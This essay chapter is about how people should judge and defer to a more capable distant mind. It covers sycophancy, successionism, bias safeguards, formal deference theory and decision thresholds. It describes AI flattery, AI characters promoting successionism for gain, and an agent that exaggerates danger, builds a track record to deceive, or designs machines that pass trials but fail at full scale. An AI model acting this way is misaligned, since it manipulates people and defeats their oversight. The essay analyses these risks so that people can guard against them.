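
Careful reasoning may not be enough protection against flattery. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues published a mathematical model of a user who follows Bayes' rule and a chatbot that favours whatever the user already thinks. In some simulated conversations, the user became confident of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot said only true things, because it chose which truths to mention. Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might flatter them did not eliminate the problem. Real users may do better or worse than simulated ones.

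Rewarding a mind for winning approval can produce a flatterer as well as a persuader (Section 5). The people at home could turn the distant mind into a flatterer over centuries if they answered its cheerful messages warmly and its gloomy ones with reproaches.

### The belief that AI should replace humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. It is an extreme example of judging minds more capable than our own favourably. Some successionists imagine a future where people live on but AIs make the decisions, while others imagine one where AIs are the only conscious beings left.

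Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, explains why such a view might spread, without asking whether it is true. He starts from the theory that brains try to reduce conflict, both between what they expect and what they observe and among their own beliefs. Conflict among beliefs is uncomfortable, so people repeat ideas that relieve it more than they repeat rival ideas. Nobody needs to design such ideas, because they can arise as people constantly combine and alter old ones.

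Kulveit thinks AI causes much of this discomfort. Most people who build it have heard the argument that humans would probably lose control to much more powerful minds, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction or want to be on the winning side. Many have learned from the last few centuries that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI.

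Successionism would resolve all of this at once. If AI is a worthy heir to humanity, its builders are heroes, nobody needs to mourn, and the future will be good. Kulveit lists existing ideas that people can use to argue for successionism: humans are cruel apes, favouring one's own species is like racism, AIs are our children, and progress can't be stopped. AI systems might spread milder versions of this view, since a chatbot character that convinces people it deserves moral concern may get more of their time and money.

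Kulveit offers no measurements, but his account makes a testable prediction. The discomfort should be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI and should grow as such AI gets nearer, so successionism should follow the same pattern. The account doesn't predict that people will choose successionism over other comforting beliefs. Kulveit says that builders more often tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build advanced AI first. People who dislike AI can also find comfort in believing that machines will never rival us.

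If successionism would spread equally well whether it was true or false, neither the number of people who believe it nor Kulveit's account of why they do is evidence of whether it is true. A wish can lead somebody to a true belief. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for this separately, in an appendix. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, ask whether beliefs formed through motivated reasoning can be justified or count as knowledge. Even if they can't, they may still be true. Discovering that you hold a belief because it comforts you is a reason to recheck the arguments for it.

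Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, and his arguments deserve an answer. He says that no authority speaks for all of humanity and could stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also compares AIs to children, whom we guide for a while and then allow to become independent.

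Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, describes a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. The moral case for such a successor starts from the claim that human lives have value because of what people can experience and do, not because of their species. If another kind of being could experience and do far more, its life might be worth more. Refusing to consider this could repeat the mistake of people who once cared only about their own tribe. Our descendants 10,000 years from now may also be as unlike us as some AIs would be.

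If Sutton's argument is sound, succession will happen, but that wouldn't make it good. Everyone will die, but doctors are still right to postpone death. The comparison with children also assumes a likeness that needs to be established, since children share their parents' biology and most of their feelings, and an AI might share neither. Faggella's argument is stronger because he requires the successor to be worthy. But someone would have to check this before handing over control, and would face every difficulty in Sections 7 and 8. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the forms we are likely to get would be good.

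Opponents of successionism also have motives to favour their conclusion. Most people want their own children to inherit the world, and would like to hear that this is morally right. An assessor who discounts an argument because its conclusion is comfortable for AI developers should also discount arguments whose conclusions are comfortable for everyone else.

### Rejecting what is merely strange

An assessor can also be too hard on the agent. Some people at home may have opposed the distant mind from the start and would enjoy hearing that it had failed. Others may dislike anything unfamiliar, as the psychiatrists of 1971 disliked the idea of giving a kidney to a stranger (Section 8).

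In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect one form of this bias. Suppose people think it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. If they also think it would be bad to reduce it, they are claiming that the present level is about the best available. That would be a surprising coincidence, since nobody chose the level for its merits, so they should be able to explain it. If they can't, they probably prefer the present level just because it is the present level.

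Suppose the distant civilisation's members live for 1,000 years, and people at home find this repulsive. The people at home should ask whether it would be better to live for 40 years than for 80. If not, they should be able to explain why 80 years is better than both a shorter life and a much longer one.

Sometimes people can give a good reason for keeping the present level. It may have evolved for reasons that still apply, or the change itself may be disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test. Imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe treatment can raise it by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and everybody will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they do something to stop it. Few people would want to damage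 their own brains to prevent this. If so, most people probably don't object to higher intelligence in itself, and their original objection may have been to change.

These tests shift the burden of proof but can't establish that a change is good. They can also mislead if the change is very large. Someone may agree that a little more solitude would be good for most people and still be right to worry about a civilisation whose members never meet. The tests also need a quantity that can go up or down. Galaxy Joe's patterns of light (Section 7) have no obvious opposite, so Joe can't use the reversal test to find out whether he dislikes them only because they are strange.

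### Protecting the verdict

The best-supported precaution is to fix the criteria before seeing the evidence, because researchers who can choose their measure afterwards can usually find one that looks good. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by an American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole difference, since other things changed over the same years and the easy discoveries may have run out.

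The people at home could list what would count as "doing well" before they open the next message. They may later have good reason to revise the list, since some standards take centuries to appear, as the examples in Section 8 show. If they do revise it, they should keep the old list, judge the message by both lists, and note whether the revision favoured the answer they wanted.

Equal scrutiny is hard to achieve just by trying. Kunda reports that people who are motivated to be accurate think harder and attend to information more carefully. But in 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave research on whether the death penalty deters murder to students who had firm views on it. Telling the students to be as objective as possible did little to reduce their bias towards their existing views. The bias was much smaller when students were told to ask, at each step, whether they would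 have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

A more reliable method is to hide the result from the people judging the evidence. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others did not. The informed assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. People at home could have one group judge the reliability of the distant mind's method of measuring its progress before learning the results. This works only for claims that the group can judge separately from the conclusions they support, and it offers no protection if the distant mind chose the method because it knew what the method would show.

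Assessors should also say in advance what would count as bad news. The experiments above did not test this, so the case for it is mainly mathematical. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that things are going well, thinks there is a 75% chance that the next message will include a full census, and says a census would raise their confidence to 80%. Their confidence must then fall to 40% if there is no census, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the current 70% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%). An assessor who says that a census would be encouraging but its absence would mean nothing is contradicting themselves. Writing down the 40% beforehand makes a missing census harder to explain away.

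The last precaution is to choose assessors who have nothing to gain. The sociologist Robert Merton listed disinterestedness among four norms of science (MacCoun 1998). A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that removing an assessor's stake in the result helps. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and occasionally checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made several changes together, so independent payment may explain only part of the improvement.

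A community can remove its assessors' financial interest in a favourable conclusion more easily than their hope for one. It could pay them the same whatever they concluded, and exclude anyone who built the distant mind or has a relative who joined it, but everybody at home would still be relieved by good news. It may help to include people who expect the worst and would enjoy being right, since they are biased in the other direction, though the two biases may not be the same size.

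## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

Once they have gathered what evidence they can, the people at home have to decide how far to rely on the distant mind's advice. Deferring to an agent means adopting its opinion, or letting it decide, instead of using your own judgement. Philosophers' attempts to define deference precisely show what an assessor would need to believe about an agent before deferring to it.

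### Copying the expert's probabilities

The simplest rule is to adopt the expert's probability for a claim as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga describes deferring completely to a weather forecaster. Given that her probability of rain is 60%, his is 60% too. Philosophers call rules of this form Reflection principles.

The Reflection rule breaks down when experts are unsure that they are the right ones to follow. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest. Suppose two minds, East and West, both advise the people at home, who want to follow the better judge but don't know which it is. East gives itself an 80% chance of being the better judge. On the supposition that East is the better judge, the people at home must give that claim a probability of 100%. But Reflection requires them to adopt the better judge's probability,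 which is 80%. They can't do both, so nobody can follow the rule with an expert who might be modest. This is a serious fault, because careful advisers often doubt themselves.

One repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. East's probability would then be 100%, and the contradiction disappears. But Dorst and colleagues show that the new rule is too weak, because it allows you to defer to an expert who is always on the wrong side.

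Suppose there is a 50% chance of a storm. Expert A gives a 20% chance of a storm when one is coming and 80% when it isn't. Everyone, including the expert, knows this pattern, but the expert doesn't know which figure is its own. This would be odd in a person, but "the expert" can also be a body of evidence that is hard to read. If the expert learned that its figure was 20%, it would conclude that a storm was certainly coming, and so would you. You therefore satisfy New Reflection, even though you would lose every bet you let this expert place for you.

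### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues count you as deferring to an expert if, whatever choice you face, you expect to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust, under which, given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your estimate is also at least t. In symbols, E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t for every quantity X and every number t.

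Expert B in this table meets the condition, and expert A doesn't. The last column gives the Brier score (Section 4).

| | Chance of a storm if one is coming | Chance of a storm if none is coming | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Expert A | 20% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Expert B | 90% | 20% | 0.025 |

If you learned that expert B's figure was 90%, you would be certain of a storm. Reflection would have you be 90% confident instead, so you can't follow it with B. You can still totally trust B, because 100% is at least 90%.

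Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if people always expect their own estimates to score best by it. One direction of the proof uses the fact that choosing estimates to be rewarded for their accuracy is itself a decision, so if the expert's probabilities are better for every decision, they are better for that one. The proofs cover cases with a finite number of possibilities.

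The condition has to hold for quantities as well as for yes-or-no questions. In a counterexample from Dorst and colleagues, retold here as a bet on the harvest, you trust the expert on every yes-or-no question but would still lose by delegating:

| Harvest | What the bet pays | Your probability | Expert's, if the harvest will be good | Expert's, if average | Expert's, if poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
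| Good | 29 | 17% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | −3 | 56% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Poor | −13 | 27% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| Expected payoff | | −0.26 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The expert will take the bet whichever harvest is coming, and you expect to lose 0.26 on it. So even if the distant mind has earned trust on every yes-or-no question about a subject, the people at home can't assume that using its probabilities will help them in a decision with several possible outcomes.

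Total trust also concerns only the expert's probabilities. In the formal account, you judge the value of each outcome by your own values. If the distant mind made the choice instead of you, it would use its own values, and total trust in its probabilities is no reason to trust those.

### An overconfident adviser who is still worth following

Most experts know one subject well, so Dorst and colleagues also define a local version of total trust, limited to a particular question. *Local Trust*, a post explaining their work, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain.

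| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | 0% |

It rains on 40% of days overall. Alice is overconfident when she says 75%, so you shouldn't copy that figure. But when she says 75% or more, it rains on exactly 75% of days, and the condition for total trust holds for her other forecasts too.

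Suppose someone offers you a bet each day that wins 10 coins if it rains and loses 27 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 73%. If you know only that it rains on 40% of days, you will always refuse. If Alice decides for you, she will accept whenever she says the chance is 75% or 100%. When she says 75%, you lose 1.1 coins on average, because the real chance is only 70%, but you win 10 whenever she says 100%. Averaged over all days, letting her decide gains you 0.30 coins a day.

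You would do even better by hearing her forecast first and correcting it, as with Cara's forecasts in Section 4. You would then bet only when she said 100%, and gain 0.67 coins a day. The people at home could correct the distant mind's rain forecasts this way, but not its claims that nobody can check.

Dorst and colleagues prove that if delegating to an expert is worthwhile for every decision about a question, you must totally trust the expert on that question. The converse, that this local total trust is always enough to make delegating worthwhile, is only a conjecture.

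### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons for believing something, while Jennifer Lackey argues that it is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with those reasons.

The main argument for replacement, which Zagzebski adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose an authority answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, you do 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of the authority's. You will disagree on 34% of questions, and the authority will be right on 79% of those. If you always follow the authority, you will be right 90% of the time. If you back your own judgement in half of the disagreements, you will be right 80% of the time.

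Lackey suggests following the authority except when you are certain that it is wrong. This improves your record only if your certainty is a good sign that the authority is mistaken, in which case you are the better judge of those questions. You also shouldn't simply defer when you know something the authority doesn't, as when a patient has secretly stopped taking her tablets and her diagnosis assumes she took them. Elga calls the expert in such a case a guru, and you should follow the opinion the guru would hold if they also had your information.

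The track-record argument settles which answer to give, but not how confident to be. In the example, the answer is right 95% of the time when you and the authority agree, and the authority is right 79% of the time when you disagree. If you ignored your own opinion, you would be 90% confident in both cases. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger likewise argues that replacement gives bad results when you already share the authority's belief.

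Your opinion adds information only if your errors are independent of the authority's. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that they usually aren't, because an authority's belief typically comes from a better evaluation of evidence that includes your own. Adding your opinion would then count that evidence twice. This seems right for a doctor who has listened to everything the patient has to say, but it is harder to assume about an agent that hears from the people at home every few years.

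Human weakness may also be a reason to replace your own view with the expert's. Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts* that ideal reasoners might give their own view a little weight and the expert's a lot, but real people tend to give their own view too much. They may do better to leave it out, especially on technical questions they can't assess at all, such as how to interpret climate data.

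### When an expert says something absurd

If an authority's word replaces all your reasons, you seem to have no reason left to reject it when it is absurd. Lackey makes this objection, and Grundmann collects examples in *Preemptive Authority*. A doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. A television forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland. Five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them works out that each owes €450.

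Grundmann replies that an authority's word replaces only the reasons you have from within that authority's subject. You can still use other reasons to doubt that what you were told is an expert judgement at all. For instance, a patient told to take more than one pill a second all day needs no medical training to see that nobody could.

He accepts that the remaining outrageous judgements will stand, but doesn't think this is a serious problem because some of them are true. For example, if you tied a rope tightly round the Earth's equator and then made it 12 metres longer, it could hang 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people expect almost no gap. A student who thinks an argument is plainly invalid should defer to a logic instructor who says it is valid, even if the instructor has no time to explain.

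How far to believe a claim that seems absurd to you depends on how often such claims turn out to be true. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, so its assertions have a likelihood ratio of 99. If only one in 1,000 absurd-seeming claims is true, this one has a 9% probability of being true even after the agent has asserted it. If one in ten is true, the probability is 92%. For absurd-seeming claims about restaurant bills, probably fewer than one in 1,000 is true. In modern physics, people's sense of absurdity is a much poorer guide, and it may be poorer still for whatever the distant mind studies.

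Worsnip points out that Lackey's objection is weaker against a wide consensus of experts, since it is hard to imagine nearly all of them asserting something ridiculous. But the distant mind has no such consensus behind it. Predatory authorities could also exploit anyone who had agreed to set their own reasons aside, though Hexsel argues that a suitably limited version of the replacement view doesn't leave people at their mercy.

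### Turning a degree of trust into a decision

Suppose the distant mind recommends building a machine to control floods, and nobody at home understands the design. Building it gains the people at home 100 if the recommendation is right and loses them 1,000 if it is wrong. If they do nothing, their payoff is 0. If the recommendation has probability p of being right, building is worth 100p − 1,000(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

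In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Even if the agent is right nine times in ten, at these stakes the people at home would lose 10 on average each time they followed it.

They can lower the threshold by reducing what they lose when the agent is wrong:

| How they proceed | Average loss if the agent is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Build it with no way back | 1,000 | 91% |
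| Build it, with a way to limit the loss to 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The same, but they notice a failure in time only 60% of the time | 460 | 82% |
| Try it at one-tenth scale first, with a trial that always reveals a failure | 100 | 50% |
| The same, but the trial reveals a failure only 80% of the time | 280 | 74% |
| The same, but failures appear only at full scale | 1,000 | 91% |

A plan is reversible in practice only if people notice the mistake in time and can still undo it. Being able to switch the machine off doesn't help if the damage is too gradual for people to notice in time, or if the town has already moved onto the flood plain.

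A trial at one-tenth scale helps because people can learn from it before they commit the other nine tenths. Its small size alone doesn't lower the threshold. The gain and the loss both shrink to a tenth, so the threshold for the trial by itself is still 91%. The figures assume that a sound machine always passes the trial.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the agent has passed the threshold. Suppose p is 0.95, so building now is worth 45 on average. If the people at home could wait a year, learn for certain whether the recommendation was right, and still gain 80 if it was, waiting would be worth 76. Building at once would be better only if p were above 98%. If waiting halved the gain, that threshold would be 95%, and if waiting eliminated the gain, it would return to 91%. Waiting only delays the benefit if the information will never arrive or couldn't change the decision.

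Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If a flood is coming and the machine would save 10,000, the threshold for building it falls to 9%. An agent that wants people to obey it therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger and insist there is no time for a trial. The assessor should estimate the gain, the loss and the harm from delay without relying on the agent, and check how the threshold would change if those estimates were wrong. For example, if the loss were 10,000 and the gain only 100, the threshold would be 99%.

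### Trusting an agent about some things and not others

People seldom trust anyone about everything. Dorst and colleagues note that we might defer to political opponents about what their favourite news network says, but not about whether the network is correct. In *Bounded Distrust*, Scott Alexander, a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News, imagines it reporting a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. He would believe the report, because inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything the network had done. An assessor can similarly believe an agent about public events while doubting its account of what they mean.

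Expertise about facts also doesn't carry over to values. Worsnip gives the example of an economist who knows which policies would maximise national income but isn't thereby an expert on whether national income matters more than equality. It is also unclear whether moral experts exist at all (Section 7). When the distant mind recommends something, the people at home should therefore ask it to separate what it expects to happen from why it thinks that would be good.

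Different ways of relying on an agent also require trust in different things:

| What the assessor does | What the assessor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Uses a result after checking it fully | Nothing about the agent |
| Uses the agent's forecast to make their own decision | Its competence and honesty on that subject |
| Lets the agent make a decision | Its competence and its aims |
| Gives the agent control they can take back | The same, and the honesty of its reports unless they can see the results themselves |
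| Gives the agent control permanently | Its competence and its aims, now and in future |

The second row is often the best available compromise. The people at home would use the distant mind's knowledge of rivers but decide for themselves which villages to protect. The compromise fails when they can't understand the options well enough to choose between them.

### How reliance can weaken the assessor

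People who always defer get less practice at judging for themselves. Worsnip describes a possible vicious circle in which people defer because they can't reliably work out the truth, and remain unable to because they defer. The opinions of people who always defer also stop being independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence (Section 6).

A study of doctors suggests that relying on an AI system can weaken people's own skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the system. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

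Losing this skill makes the same agent riskier to follow. In the table of thresholds, people who noticed 60% of failures in time needed to be 82% confident before building the machine. If years of relying on the agent reduced that share to 20%, they would need to be 89% confident. They might not realise this, because a community that has stopped noticing mistakes will think the agent is making fewer of them.

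As a precaution, the assessor can write down an answer before hearing the agent's. The assessor can still follow the agent, so little is lost except the time it takes. Doing this gives the assessor practice, keeps the assessor's errors more independent of the agent's, and provides a record of who was right when the two disagreed.

### A worked verdict

Suppose the distant mind, which has been right in 98% of several hundred forecasts about rain and rivers, now recommends the flood machine. Nobody has been able to test its honesty on matters that people at home can't check, and nobody knows what it wants. The people at home guess there is an 80% chance that it is honest with them and a 70% chance that its aims are close enough to theirs.

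They generously assume that the mind's good record extends to machines (Section 4). If it is honest and its aims are compatible with theirs, its recommendation is right 98% of the time. Otherwise they put the figure at 50%, because an agent with other plans may still give good advice when that serves those plans. If honesty and compatible aims are independent, there is a 56% chance that the mind has both. The probability that the recommendation is right is therefore 0.56 × 0.98 + 0.44 × 0.5, or about 77%. That is well below 91%, so they shouldn't build the machine at full scale if they can't undo it.

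| What the people at home could establish | Chance that the recommendation is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 77% |
| That its competence is perfect | 78% |
| That it is honest | 84% |
| That its aims are compatible | 88% |
| That it is honest and its aims are compatible | 98% |

Another thousand correct rain forecasts would hardly help, because the doubt is almost entirely about the mind's honesty and aims. Honesty and compatible aims may also be correlated, but even if every agent with compatible aims were honest, the chance that the mind had both would be 70%, and its recommendation would be right 84% of the time.

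A trial at one-tenth scale is worthwhile if it reveals 80% of failures, since 77% is above the 74% needed in that case. But when the recommendation is wrong, the mind is dishonest or wants something else in about 95% of cases, and such a mind might design a machine that fails only at full scale. If the trial revealed only half of those failures, the people at home would lose 47 on average by going ahead, and it would have to reveal about 74% of them to be worthwhile. They should therefore design the trial themselves, and hold it only if they have good reason to think it would expose a machine built to pass. If they can't design such a trial and the floods aren't urgent, they should wait.

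People can keep using the agent's rain forecasts for everyday decisions, such as when to plant, where a mistake does about as much harm as a success does good and they will soon see the result. They should be more careful about risking a great deal on a forecast, because a deceiver would first build up a good record on small matters.

The agent's report that its own projects are going very well deserves much less weight. If there is an 80% chance that the agent is honest, and a 70% chance that an honest report matches what the people at home would mean by "well", the formula in Section 2 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If they started at even odds, they should now be about 63% confident.

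If the mind asked for permanent control of their rivers, they should refuse. Suppose a permanent mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as success would do good. They would then need to be 99% confident that the mind's aims are compatible with theirs, and they are only 70% confident.
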